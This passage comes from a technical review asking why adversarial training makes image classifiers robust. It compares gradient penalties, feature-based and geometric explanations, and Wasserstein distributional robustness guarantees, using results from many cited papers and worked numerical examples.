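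The first-order formula would give the clean loss and the penalty equal weight. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues weighted the penalty 1.5 times as heavily as the clean loss. Raising this ratio to about 2.3 increased robust accuracy to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy to about 76%. The extra weight may partly compensate for the curvature the formula leaves out.

Training with the penalty takes five passes through the network per batch, compared with eight for three-step PGD training, and took 63% as long. It also avoided the collapse that affects one-step methods. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the same kind of network using FGSM with random starts, it was 52% accurate against FGSM attacks at epoch 57 but less than 10% accurate against PGD attacks.

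Adversarial training still scores higher than a gradient penalty. With adversarial training, the larger Swin-L reached 59.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. Its average ℓ1 gradient norm was 34, compared with 2,408 for a Swin-L trained normally, a sharp drop like those in ResNet-50 and Swin-B.

### Why the activation function matters

Swin-B uses GELU activations, which resemble ReLU but bend gradually around zero instead of having a sharp corner. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suspected that this was why their penalty worked so well. They tested the idea by replacing the ReLU units in a ResNet-50 with GELU or SiLU, another smooth activation, and training each version both ways on ImageNet:

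| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: AutoAttack | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GELU added 23 points to the penalised network's robust accuracy and only one point to the adversarially trained network's.

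One reason is that a penalty computed at clean images misses ReLU units that a small input change would switch on. Suppose a unit receives 100x − 1 from a single input x, and a data point lies at x = 0. With ReLU, the unit is off at that point, so its slope is zero and it adds nothing to the penalty, even if its weights change slightly. But at x = 0.02 the unit is on, with a slope of 100. With GELU, the slope at x = 0 is already about −8, so the penalty includes the unit and training can adjust it. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.02 can reach the steep part with either activation, because it evaluates the loss away from the data point.

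The other reason, which Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues emphasise, concerns optimisation. Minimising the penalty by gradient descent requires calculating how the input gradient changes as the weights change. In a ReLU network this calculation leaves out the jumps in the input gradient, so a step that should shrink the input gradient may fail to do so.

The results point mainly to the optimisation problem. The ReLU network's clean accuracy fell to 17%, so it was failing at the training objective itself. If the penalty had only missed some steep regions nearby, the network could have satisfied it and stayed accurate on clean images while remaining easy to fool. Even with smooth activations, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues needed an adaptive optimiser such as Adam and a very low initial learning rate to keep performance from crashing.

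ReLU does not rule out gradient penalties altogether, since Simon-Gabriel and colleagues and Finlay and Oberman both used them with ReLU networks. But Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used a very small attack, and Finlay and Oberman replaced the gradient with a difference between two loss values, so training never had to differentiate a gradient. Some of the earlier shortfall therefore probably arose because the penalty was not trained properly, which is not evidence against the smoothness reading.

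### What the remaining gap means

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues write that minimising the gradient norm is responsible for 92% of state-of-the-art robust accuracy. This figure is a ratio of two accuracies (51.58/56.12), so it doesn't measure how much of the robustness small gradients cause. CURE's curvature penalty reached a similar proportion on CIFAR-10, and two separate causes can't each account for most of the same effect.

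More likely, the two penalties overlap. In Swin-B, the gradient penalty reduced the norm of the loss's Hessian by about six orders of magnitude, even though it contains no curvature term. So this experiment, like the CURE experiment, does not separate the effect of slope from that of curvature.

Measurements between the clean image and the attacked one give the best clue to the gap. At the clean images, the penalised and adversarially trained Swin-B networks have almost the same gradient and curvature. Their average ℓ2 gradient norms are both 0.31, and their Hessian norms are 0.79 and 0.75. As the input moves towards the attacked image, the gradient and curvature grow faster in the penalised network, and its loss ends up higher. Its average departure from linearity within the budget is about 2.3 times as large. Adversarial training thus seems to gain its last few points by keeping the loss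 flat further from the data, a form of smoothness that a penalty at the data points does not enforce.

Computing the penalty at other points had mixed results. Ten further epochs with random noise added to the images raised the penalised network's robust accuracy only from 51.7% to 52.0%. A network penalised on attacked images reached 56.5%, slightly above adversarial training. But that network had already been adversarially trained and was trained with the penalty for one epoch, so most of its robustness was there at the start.

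The gap could also come from the training settings. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' penalised network was 39.6% accurate under AutoAttack and their adversarially trained network 42.1%. The penalised network was 8 points more accurate on clean images, so the two networks differed in how they balanced clean accuracy against robustness as well as in training method. The adversarial baseline was also weak compared with the 50.5% that Pan and Yao measured for PGD training with averaged weights. A gap of two or three points between such networks is therefore weak evidence for or against a shared mechanism.

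The two networks would still differ if they were equally accurate. The adversarially trained Swin-B has large gradients on most of the clean images it misclassifies, while the penalised one often has small gradients there. The adversarially trained network's gradients also contain more values close to zero, mostly in the green channel. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues could not explain this, and penalising the green channel more heavily didn't help.

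In a further experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained Swin-B to align the gradient of a class score with the edges in the image, with no term for the gradient's size in the training objective. The network reached 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, about 60% of the accuracy achieved with adversarial training. This suggests that the gradient's direction matters as well as its size, although the training may have shrunk the gradient indirectly.

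### Satisfying the penalty without becoming robust

A gradient penalty can be at its minimum while the model is still vulnerable. In a doctoral thesis, Ma (2025) constructs a linear regression problem in which the data vary along only the first of many inputs. Gradient descent learns the correct first weight and leaves the others at their random starting values, since they don't affect the model's predictions on the training data. The model then fits the data exactly, so the input gradient of its squared-error loss is zero at every data point. Penalising that gradient would therefore change nothing.

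An attacker can still exploit the unused inputs. With 3,072 inputs, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.01, the attack moves the output by about 0.77. All of the resulting loss comes from the second-order term. Ma shows that an expansion with this term reproduces the loss under attack exactly, so a second-order penalty can fully replace adversarial training in this example.

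Gradient penalties are less reliable on deep networks. Ma derived a penalty called SOAR from an upper bound on the second-order approximation of the loss. On CIFAR-10 it greatly improved accuracy under PGD, but accuracy dropped under AutoAttack. One likely reason is saturation, which lowers the penalty without making the network harder to fool. When Ma computed the penalty at clean images, the average probability of the network's top class was 99.99%, compared with 98.1% for ordinary training and 70.3% for PGD training. Computing the penalty after a one-step attack reduced that average to 97.7%.

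Small derivatives can mislead in this way, so *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) recommends reporting the size of the derivatives of a network's outputs along with the attack settings.

The penalised Swin-B does not seem to have this problem. AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack, and adding attacks with other loss functions raised the success rate by only 0.08 points. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tested the penalised network on PGD examples built against the adversarially trained one. It was 63.6% accurate on these, but only 54% accurate on PGD examples built from its own gradients. If those gradients had been uninformative, the transferred examples would probably have reduced its accuracy more.

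### Newer replacements and their limits

Other changes to the network can also make it easier to train with the penalty. In *Improving Gradient Regularization using Complex-Valued Neural Networks*, Yeats, Chen and Li (2021) used networks that compute with complex numbers. They found less conflict between fitting the labels and shrinking the gradient in these networks. With a gradient penalty, the networks were more robust than real-valued networks of similar size and computational requirements, and approached the robustness of real-valued networks trained with multi-step attacks. The tests used small images of house numbers and clothing, according to Duke University's *Imaginary Numbers Protect AI From Very Real Threats*.

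Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, removed input gradients from training. Their method uses the fact that a ReLU layer outputs the average of a vector and its absolute value. Taking the absolute value doesn't change the vector's length, so the operation can be written as a mirror reflection. Doing this in every layer splits the network into a part that is the same for all inputs and a correction that depends on the input. In a network with L layers, the correction responds to at most L − 1 directions in the input space, which can be found using the network's ordinary forward computation. Training then penalises the network's response along those directions.

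To check that the directions matter, Johnson and Rim removed them from adversarial perturbations. The attack's success rate fell from 28.0% to 9.2%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 25.4%. Training with the penalty took about as much compute as 2.8 steps of PGD. The resulting networks matched three-step PGD training for perturbations up to 2% of the image's ℓ2 length, and 40-step training up to 1.2%, but did worse than PGD training on larger perturbations.

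This is further evidence that controlling a network's slope is enough to defend against very small perturbations, even without computing an input gradient. But Johnson and Rim tested only MNIST, with budgets far below the usual ones. Ross and Doshi-Velez used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 for adversarial training, which allows perturbations at least 30% as long as the image. That is 15 times the largest size at which the new method kept up with three-step PGD training.

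## What else could explain why adversarial training works?

Robust networks almost always have small input gradients near the data, but these could be a by-product of some other change that adversarial training makes. Perhaps the network stops using fragile features, or its hidden units become cleaner. Perhaps it trains on inputs that the original data lacked, or assigns fewer inputs to each class. These explanations are mostly compatible with smoothness, but some of their predictions don't follow from it alone.

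### Predictive but fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that image datasets contain patterns that people can't see but that predict the label, even on new images. Networks come to rely on these patterns because ordinary training rewards anything predictive. A small perturbation can reverse the patterns so that they no longer predict the label, so adversarial training teaches the network not to rely on them.

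In their definition, a feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Its usefulness is the average of y·f(x), where the label y is +1 or −1. A useful feature is non-robust if this average becomes negative when an attacker changes each input, within the budget, to make y·f(x) as low as possible. Suppose two features both have a usefulness of 0.3, and the attacker can lower the first average by 0.1 and the second by 0.5. The averages become 0.2 and −0.2, so the second feature now points to the wrong label on average.

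To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues built a version of the CIFAR-10 training set that kept only the features an adversarially trained network uses. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and changed its pixels by gradient descent until it produced similar activations to the original in the robust network's last hidden layer. They gave the new image the original's label. Features that the robust network didn't use still came mostly from the unrelated image, so they had no connection to the label.

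A new network given only ordinary training on these images had good accuracy on the original test images, both clean and attacked. When Ilyas and colleagues built the dataset from an ordinary network instead, the new network did well on clean images but had almost no robustness. Both results held when the new network had a different architecture, so the images did not just encode the first network's weights.

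They also built datasets in which only fragile features pointed to the assigned label. They perturbed each image slightly until an ordinary network put it in a different class, then relabelled it as that class, so that a picture of a dog might carry the label "cat". In one version they picked the new class at random. In the other, the original class determined the new one, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. New networks trained on these datasets had the following accuracies on normal, correctly labelled test images:

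| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The 43.7% accuracy is the most striking result, because random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10% and a network that had learned from the visible content would be wrong almost every time.

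Smoothness doesn't predict this. A network could be steep in meaningless directions, and another network would learn nothing about real images from perturbations along them. The feature account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since different networks learn the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on perturbed images built using a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often.

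Fragile features are not the only cause of adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't exploit such features, and that a network trained on them can't learn to classify real images.

The best reply in favour of the smoothness explanation is that a feature's fragility depends on its slope. An attacker can shift a linear feature by at most ε times the dual norm of its gradient, so a non-robust feature is one that is too steep relative to its usefulness. A network that stops relying on such features becomes less steep.

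The theoretical model in the same paper shows the two changes happening together. Inputs from the two classes follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and covariance Σ, and the classifier uses the sign of x·Σ⁻¹μ. For an ℓ2 attacker with a small enough budget, Ilyas and colleagues proved that adversarial training (in a slightly relaxed form) still learns the true mean but replaces Σ with

½Σ + (1/λ)I + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²),

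where I is the identity matrix and 1/λ grows with the budget.

Suppose one input has mean ±1 and standard deviation 1, and another, independent of it, has mean ±0.1 and standard deviation 0.1. They are equally predictive, but a much smaller perturbation reverses the second. Ordinary training gives them weights of 1 and 10. With 1/λ = 0.1, adversarial training gives them weights of about 0.84 and 0.73. The slope of the score falls from 10 to 1.1, and the distance from a class mean to the decision boundary rises from 0.20 to 0.82. Clean accuracy falls from 92% to 86% because the classifier makes less use of the second input. In this model, relying less on the fragile input is the same change as reducing the slope.

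### Cleaner hidden units

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, attribute networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples partly to the training process instead of the data. They argue that ordinary training leaves "small dense mixtures" in a network's hidden weights, and that adversarial training removes them.

Suppose a hidden unit responds to a mixture of patterns, with a weight of 1 on the pattern it should detect and 0.01 on each of 10,000 others. Few of the others appear in any natural image, so the extra weights do little harm. But an attacker who shifts all 10,000 by 0.01 changes the unit's input by 1, as much as if the whole intended pattern had appeared.

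Allen-Zhu and Li proved that a ReLU network can be vulnerable to perturbations of some small size after ordinary training, but robust to every perturbation of that size after adversarial training with a simple gradient-based attack, not just the ones the attack finds. The guarantee can't extend to all networks and perturbation sizes, since one-step adversarial training sometimes collapses.

Under purification, a robust network may keep much the same features in a cleaner form, whereas under Ilyas and colleagues' account it gives some of them up. The traces also need not predict the label, so purification could explain adversarial examples like Nakkiran's. In the example, removing the traces cuts the ℓ1 norm of the unit's weights from 101 to 1, so purification could be how adversarial training makes the network less steep. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025)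 proposes superposition as a related cause. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap.

### Filling gaps in the training data

In their 2023 survey *AI Alignment*, Ji, Qiu and colleagues treat adversarial training as a way to add missing inputs to the training distribution. If adversarial training works mainly for this reason, robustness should be strongest around the training images.

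On CIFAR-10, adversarial robustness can generalise poorly. The accuracies that Yang and colleagues report imply that their adversarially trained network withstood PGD on about 93% of training images but only 44% of test images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), which mostly studies classifiers whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 by construction, concludes that the hard part is learning robust classifiers that generalise well, which makes the amount of training data important. Guaranteeing smoothness therefore doesn't remove the need for data.

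Yang and colleagues also tried to narrow the gap between training and test robust accuracy with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. On SVHN, the gap shrank from 26 points to 6, robust accuracy on test images rose from 54.2% to 57.9%, and the network's local Lipschitz constant at those images fell from 16.5 to 11.7. On CIFAR-10, dropout slightly lowered the robust accuracy of adversarial training, and the constant rose from 26 to 32. On both datasets, the network that was smoother around test images was also more robust on them. More data may therefore help by extending the smooth region to new images, which would make data and smoothness parts of one explanation.

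However, the extra inputs don't seem essential. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained on only clean ImageNet images with a gradient penalty and came within 5 points of adversarial training. Random noise also adds new inputs but helps very little, so data expansion doesn't explain why adversarial inputs help so much.

### How much of the input space each class takes up

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They consider the set of all inputs, including ones that look like noise, that a network assigns to a given class with a probability above 90%. If this set nearly fills the input space, every image is close to it, and a small perturbation can move the image into it.

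To sample the set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient that raises the class's probability until it passes 90%. They then measure how many directions the samples vary in, using the participation ratio

(v₁ + … + v_D)² / (v₁² + … + v_D²),

where v₁ to v_D are the variances along the samples' principal directions. If k directions have equal variance and the others have none, the ratio is k.

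For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the photographs in a class. On ImageNet, it was over 130,000 out of 150,528 for an ordinary ResNet-50, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, had a ratio above 135,000 both for descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" and for a meaningless string of letters. Salvatore and colleagues call the gap between networks and photographs "exponential misalignment", because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension.

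They predicted that more robust networks would have lower ratios, and found this across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The most robust had ratios of about 250, and noise had to move further to reach 90%. For three classes in one of these networks, with ratios between 80 and 140, the samples began to look like deer, dogs and horses, which a small slope alone does not imply.

But this is a correlation, and the ratio is not independent of smoothness. If a tiny change is enough to bring noise to 90%, the samples are still nearly pure noise. Pure noise varies about equally in every direction, so its ratio is close to 3,072. A high ratio may therefore partly reflect how steep the network is. The ratio can also stay high while robustness improves a lot. One network with 43% robust accuracy had ratios from about 1,400 to 3,016, depending on the class.

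Confidence could also explain part of the difference. Robust networks typically assign 60–70% probability to the right class on test images they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often assign at least 95%, so 90% is harder for robust networks to reach. Multiplying all the logits by a constant greater than 1 would make 90% easier to reach without changing any decision or the true robustness. Repeating the measurement after this rescaling would show how much of the difference is due to confidence.

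### Equal smoothness, unequal robustness

The most direct evidence that smoothness is not enough comes from Yang and colleagues, who estimated each network's local Lipschitz constant within the perturbation budget and averaged it over the test images. The table lists some of their CIFAR-10 networks, attacked with 10 steps of PGD at about 8/255. TRADES, from Zhang and colleagues, is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images.

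| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Local Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 426 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.7% | 21.3% | 29 |
| Local linearity penalty | 91.4% | 22.1% | 95 |
| Adversarial | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26 |
| TRADES, weak penalty | 85.0% | 43.7% | 28 |
| TRADES, strong penalty | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13 |

The gradient-penalised network was almost as smooth as the adversarially trained one but half as robust. It was also three times as smooth as the network with the local linearity penalty, but no more robust. On Restricted ImageNet, the less smooth network was more robust. A TRADES network with a constant of 2,145 was 79.9% accurate under attack, compared with 62.1% for a gradient-penalised network with a constant of 887.

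Robustness also depends on the correct class's lead, as in Yang and colleagues' proof, and the gradient-penalised network may have had small leads. It fitted its training data less well, with 94.9% clean accuracy on training images compared with 99.8% for adversarial training. It was also robust on only about 25% of its training images, which suggests that it probably never achieved large enough leads for its slope, rather than mainly failing to generalise. This would save the smoothness reading, but only by adding a second requirement, large leads, which adversarial training meets and a gradient penalty may not.

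Smoothness everywhere isn't necessary for robustness either. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) gives the example of two training points from different classes and a classifier whose output jumps from one label to the other exactly halfway between them. The jump makes the classifier's Lipschitz constant infinite, but no perturbation shorter than half the distance between the points changes the label it assigns to either one.

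### Steering gradients towards edges

Swin-B also became fairly robust when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues aligned its class-score gradients with image edges, without directly penalising the gradients' size. For each image, they picked the class at random, favouring classes to which the network assigned a higher probability. After 128 epochs of training, clean accuracy was 76.8%, about the same as with adversarial training.

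The gain in robustness fits the feature account, since people also use edges to recognise objects. Smoothness could explain it too, because an ℓ∞ attack is weaker when the gradient is concentrated on fewer pixels. A gradient of ℓ2 length 1 has an ℓ1 norm of 100 if it is spread evenly over 10,000 pixels, but only 10 if it is spread evenly over 100, so, to first order, the attack raises the loss a tenth as much in the second case.

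Concentration can't be the whole explanation. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 to align only the absolute size of the gradient at each pixel with the edges. The cosine similarity reached 0.96, but accuracy under 10-step PGD was just 2.8%, compared with 25.5% for aligning the signed gradient and 38.2% for adversarial training. In the failed version, the gradient lay on the edges but kept flipping sign between nearby pixels. A network that depends on such fine patterns may need large weights to detect them, which would make it steep again. The paper doesn't report gradient norms for the edge-trained networks, so it isn't clear whether the successful version worked by reducing the slope.

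### Two measurements that seem to conflict

Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, seem to find that adversarial training raises the average input-gradient norm, the opposite of what we would expect if it worked by smoothing the model. To select training examples that are easy to learn, they averaged the ℓ2 norm of each example's input gradient over all training epochs, then normalised the averages. On CIFAR-100, these scores tended to be higher under adversarial training.

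This is weak evidence about the finished network. The average includes early epochs, when the loss and its gradient are often still large, and adversarial training usually takes longer to fit the data. Normalising can also reverse a comparison. If ordinary training gives averages of 1, 2 and 100, and adversarial training gives 1, 1.5 and 2, dividing each set by its maximum gives means of 0.34 and 0.75. The adversarial set then has the larger mean, although none of its original values was larger. Ramesh and colleagues do not say which normalisation they used. Direct measurements of finished ImageNet networks, such as those by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, show much smaller gradients after adversarial training.

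Another of their measurements suggests that a robust network replaces fragile features with a richer set of others, rather than only discarding them. In the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18, which has 512 units, 12 directions accounted for 95% of the variance after ordinary training, compared with 143 after adversarial training. This result doesn't contradict Salvatore and colleagues, who measured inputs rather than hidden layers.

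*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* reports mixed results that are similarly puzzling. Its gradient maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the predicted class's logit, became steadier under input noise, as one would expect if curvature had fallen. But they became less stable relative to the output. Relative output stability, a measure for which lower is better, rose from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 11.03 to 13.12 on a dataset of clothing images.

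This measure divides the relative change in the map by the change in the logits. Suppose a small perturbation changes an ordinary network's map by 10% and its logits by 0.5, giving a score of 0.2. If adversarial training reduces these changes to 6% and 0.2, the score worsens to 0.3 even though both the map and the logits are steadier. Adversarial training also leaves more of the map close to zero, where a tiny absolute change is a large relative one. The worse score is a reason for caution about using these maps as explanations, but it isn't good evidence that the network became less smooth.

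### How to tell the accounts apart

Feature selection, purification and smoothness can all occur in the same network, because fragile features and dense mixtures both make the output change sharply with small changes in the input. This makes the three explanations hard to tell apart by comparing trained networks. Varying one factor while holding the other two fixed would be more useful.

Ilyas and colleagues' method for building a robust dataset could test whether a gradient penalty selects the same robust features as adversarial training. Researchers could build one dataset from a gradient-penalised network and another from an adversarially trained network with the same robust accuracy, then give new networks ordinary training on each. If the new networks were equally robust, a gradient penalty would probably be enough to select the robust features. If those trained on the dataset from the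 adversarially trained network were more robust, adversarial training would be affecting the features in a way that a gradient penalty does not.

Researchers could use the same method to distinguish feature selection from purification. They could remove the fragile features from a dataset, then compare ordinary and adversarial training on what remains. Adversarial training should add little if it works mainly by stopping the network from using those features, but it should still help a lot if ordinary training creates dense mixtures whatever the data contain. Ilyas and colleagues found that a network trained on their robust dataset fell short of the adversarially trained network used to build that dataset, so there may be a second cause. But the shortfall could also arise because the edited images differ from real test images.

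## What does smoothness guarantee when inputs shift, and are the conditions met?

A model whose loss changes slowly with its input should perform about as well on slightly changed inputs, whether the change comes from an attacker or a new camera. Several theorems make this precise for whole distributions of inputs. They are useful only if the shift is small in the chosen norm, the correct labels stay the same, and the loss also changes slowly around the new inputs. Trained networks often fail the last condition even on test images from the original dataset.

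### Measuring a shift

Wasserstein distances measure how far the original inputs must move to match the shifted ones. W1 is the smallest average distance achievable by pairing each original input with a shifted one. W2 is the smallest achievable root-mean-square distance, which gives long moves more weight, and W∞ is the smallest achievable maximum distance.

Suppose a faulty camera brightens one photograph in 16 by 0.1, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, and leaves the rest unchanged. Each affected photograph moves by 0.1, or 25.5/255, in the ℓ∞ norm. If the best pairing matches each original photograph with the faulty camera's version of it, W1 is 1.6/255, W2 is 6.4/255 and W∞ is 25.5/255. If the camera brightens every photograph by 0.1, all three distances are 25.5/255.

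*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) explains why this measure suits shifted data. Some alternatives, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, become infinite when two distributions have no inputs in common. Two collections of photographs rarely contain exactly the same image, so those measures don't distinguish a slight change of lighting from a completely different subject.

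Kumar and colleagues require inputs to keep their labels when they shift, and enforce this by making the distance between two examples infinite if their labels differ. This also rules out changes in how common each label is. If a disease is more common at a new hospital, the share of scans labelled "ill" goes up, and no pairing of old scans with new ones can keep every label unchanged. The distance between the two sets of scans is then infinite and the guarantees provide no useful bound, even if healthy and diseased scans look just as they did before.

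### What a bounded slope guarantees

If the loss has Lipschitz constant L for every label, then

|expected loss after the shift − expected loss before it| ≤ L × W1.

The bound holds because moving one input by a distance t changes its loss by at most L × t, and the average of t over the pairs in the best pairing is W1. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, states this bound and shows that it is exact if inputs can move without limit and the loss reaches its steepest slope far from the data.

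The constant has to hold everywhere the inputs might go, and a limit on the average move lets a few inputs go very far. Suppose the earlier linear classifier has ‖w‖₁ = 7 and every input has a margin of 2. Moving every input by up to 0.1 in ℓ∞ could raise its logistic loss from 0.127 to 0.241. If the limit of 0.1 applies only to the average move, an adversary can leave 99% of the inputs alone and move the other 1% by 10, which raises the expected loss to 0.81. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, proved that the upper limit on the expected loss for such a classifier is the clean loss plus r‖w‖∗, where r is the W1 radius. Here that is 0.127 + 0.7, or 0.827. Pixel values can't move by 10, but moving a tenth of the inputs by 1 would still raise the expected loss to 0.61.

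The W1 guarantee depends on the Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest slope anywhere, including places with no data. Kumar and colleagues note that this constant becomes extremely large for deep networks. The bound still holds for them, but it is usually too loose to rule out any loss value.

### Adversarial training covers a W∞ ball

Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the loss under the worst distribution in some set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), traces the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

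Adversarial training is the W∞ version of this problem. It minimises the worst expected loss over all distributions within W∞ distance ε of the training data. This holds because a W∞ limit applies to each input separately, so the worst distribution moves every input to the worst point within distance ε of it. Gao and colleagues prove this for datasets of any size, without a small-ε approximation.

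A low loss under attack therefore guarantees a low loss under every shift that moves each input by at most ε, whether or not the shift is adversarial. It also limits the error rate, because every misclassified input has a cross-entropy loss of at least log 2, or 0.693. With an expected loss of 0.241 under attack, the model can misclassify at most 35% of the shifted inputs.

Unlike the W1 bound, this bound needs no limit on the slope far from the data, but it holds only if the attack finds the true maximum loss. It also covers only inputs within ε of the examples on which the loss was measured. A low attacked loss on the training set therefore covers training images shifted by up to ε, but not new photographs, which are much further than ε from the training images.

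### Uneven shifts and the root-mean-square penalty

Weather and lighting change some pictures more than others, so a limit on how far any input can move describes many natural shifts poorly. W2 allows some inputs to move further than others, but it gives long moves more weight than W1 does.

For a small radius r, the worst shift within a Wp ball raises the expected loss by about

r · (E‖∇ℓ‖∗^q)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

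Here E is the average over the data and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. An adversary who moves input i by a distance tᵢ can raise the loss on that input by about ‖∇ℓᵢ‖∗ × tᵢ. Hölder's inequality, which bounds the average of a product, gives the largest possible average increase when the p-th-power average of the distances is at most r.

With p = ∞, q is 1 and the formula becomes r times the average gradient norm, which is the first-order penalty from adversarial training. With p = 2, q is also 2 and the penalty is r times the root-mean-square norm. For two training points with gradient norms of 1 and 9, the average is 5 and the root-mean-square is 6.4. The penalty is larger with p = 2 because a W2 adversary can move the steeper point nine times as far as the other. With r = 0.1, it moves the steeper point by 0.141 and the other by 0.016.

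Ross and Doshi-Velez penalised the average squared input-gradient norm, while the W2 formula uses the square root of that average. If the root-mean-square norm at the solution is G, setting λ = r/(2G) gives both penalties the same gradient with respect to the weights there. To first order, then, double backpropagation trains the model against a W2 shift measured in ℓ2.

The formula needs the gradient to stay roughly constant as the inputs move. Gao proves that for p = 2 the error is at most h·r², where h is the largest rate at which the gradient changes. For the small model with output 3x₁ − 4x₂, h is 25 in the ℓ2 norm, so the error at r = 0.1 is at most 0.25. At the point (1, 0.5), the actual error is half that. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) derive the formula for any p above 1 under the weaker assumption that the loss is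 Lipschitz, but they do not bound the error at a particular radius.

The formula also yields an attack. It works like PGD but takes longer steps on images with larger gradients and keeps the whole set of images within the allowed Wp distance. Ordinary FGSM and PGD are the special case p = ∞ with an ℓ∞ norm. The attack uses a loss that is flat on images the network already misclassifies, so it doesn't perturb them.

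An adversary with a shared budget can reduce accuracy far more than one with the same limit on each image. Suppose a classifier is right on every image and each image is exactly 0.04 from the decision boundary. If no image can move more than 0.03, accuracy stays at 100%. With a W2 budget of 0.03, the adversary can move 56% of the images by just over 0.04 and leave the rest unchanged, because 0.56 × 0.04² is just under 0.03². Accuracy then falls to 44%. Robust accuracy on a standard benchmark is therefore a poor guide to accuracy under uneven shifts of the same nominal size.

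In a follow-up, *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) trained against W2 shifts directly. They took five networks that were already robust to ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10 and trained them for up to 20 more epochs, with a W2 radius of 8/255 in ℓ∞. This improved robustness to W2 attacks and left robustness to ordinary attacks about the same. The gains were smaller for networks whose earlier training had used 20 to 100 million synthetic images. Because they tested with the same family of gradient attacks used in training, some of the improvement could disappear under a stronger or gradient-free attack.

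### A certificate that can be computed

Both the W1 bound and the small-radius formula are hard to use on a real network, since one needs a global constant and the other has an unknown error. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, found a way around this by charging the adversary for distance. For each training input x₀, their method finds the point x that maximises

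ℓ(x) − γ‖x − x₀‖₂²,

and then updates the weights using the loss at that point. Apart from the notation, this is the attacker whose best move produced the squared gradient penalty, with γ = 1/(4λ). Sinha and colleagues work with the actual loss instead of its linear approximation.

Write φ(x₀) for the maximum. For any γ, the expected loss under a shift with mean squared distance ρ is at most

γρ + the average of φ over the data.

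At the usual point in the small model, γ = 25 gives φ = 1. For a shift of 0.1 (so ρ = 0.01), the certificate is 1.25, while the true worst case is 1.125. For a shift of 0.2, the certificate equals the true worst case of 2, because 0.2 is the adversary's optimal shift when γ = 25.

The certificate is valid only if the method finds the maximum, and smoothness makes this possible. When γ is large enough for the distance penalty to outweigh the curvature of the loss, the problem has a single peak, and gradient ascent finds it quickly. In the small model, γ has to exceed 12.5. Protection against larger shifts corresponds to a smaller γ, so the guarantee no longer holds once the shifts are large enough to bring γ below this threshold. ReLU networks have no such threshold because their gradients jump. Sinha and colleagues proved that finding the maximum for these networks is NP-hard and recommended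 smooth activations such as ELU.

They tested the method on MNIST with an ELU network, where the single-peak condition held for 98% of the training images. Every method they compared reached at least 99% clean accuracy. Their network withstood PGD attacks better than networks trained with FGSM or PGD at a matching ℓ2 budget, and its loss was the most stable around test images. They attribute the robustness to smaller gradients near the data, which is consistent with viewing adversarial training as smoothness regularisation. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about as long as other adversarial methods take.

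At large budgets the method lost its guarantee and did worse than its competitors. The certificate also needs an extra statistical error term, which depends on how flexible the network is, to cover the population from which the training data came. Sinha and colleagues left this term out of their plots and acknowledged that the full bound may be too large for security-critical use. Computing the certificate on test images avoids the term, but the result then applies only to shifts of that test set.

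### How large is an ordinary change in brightness?

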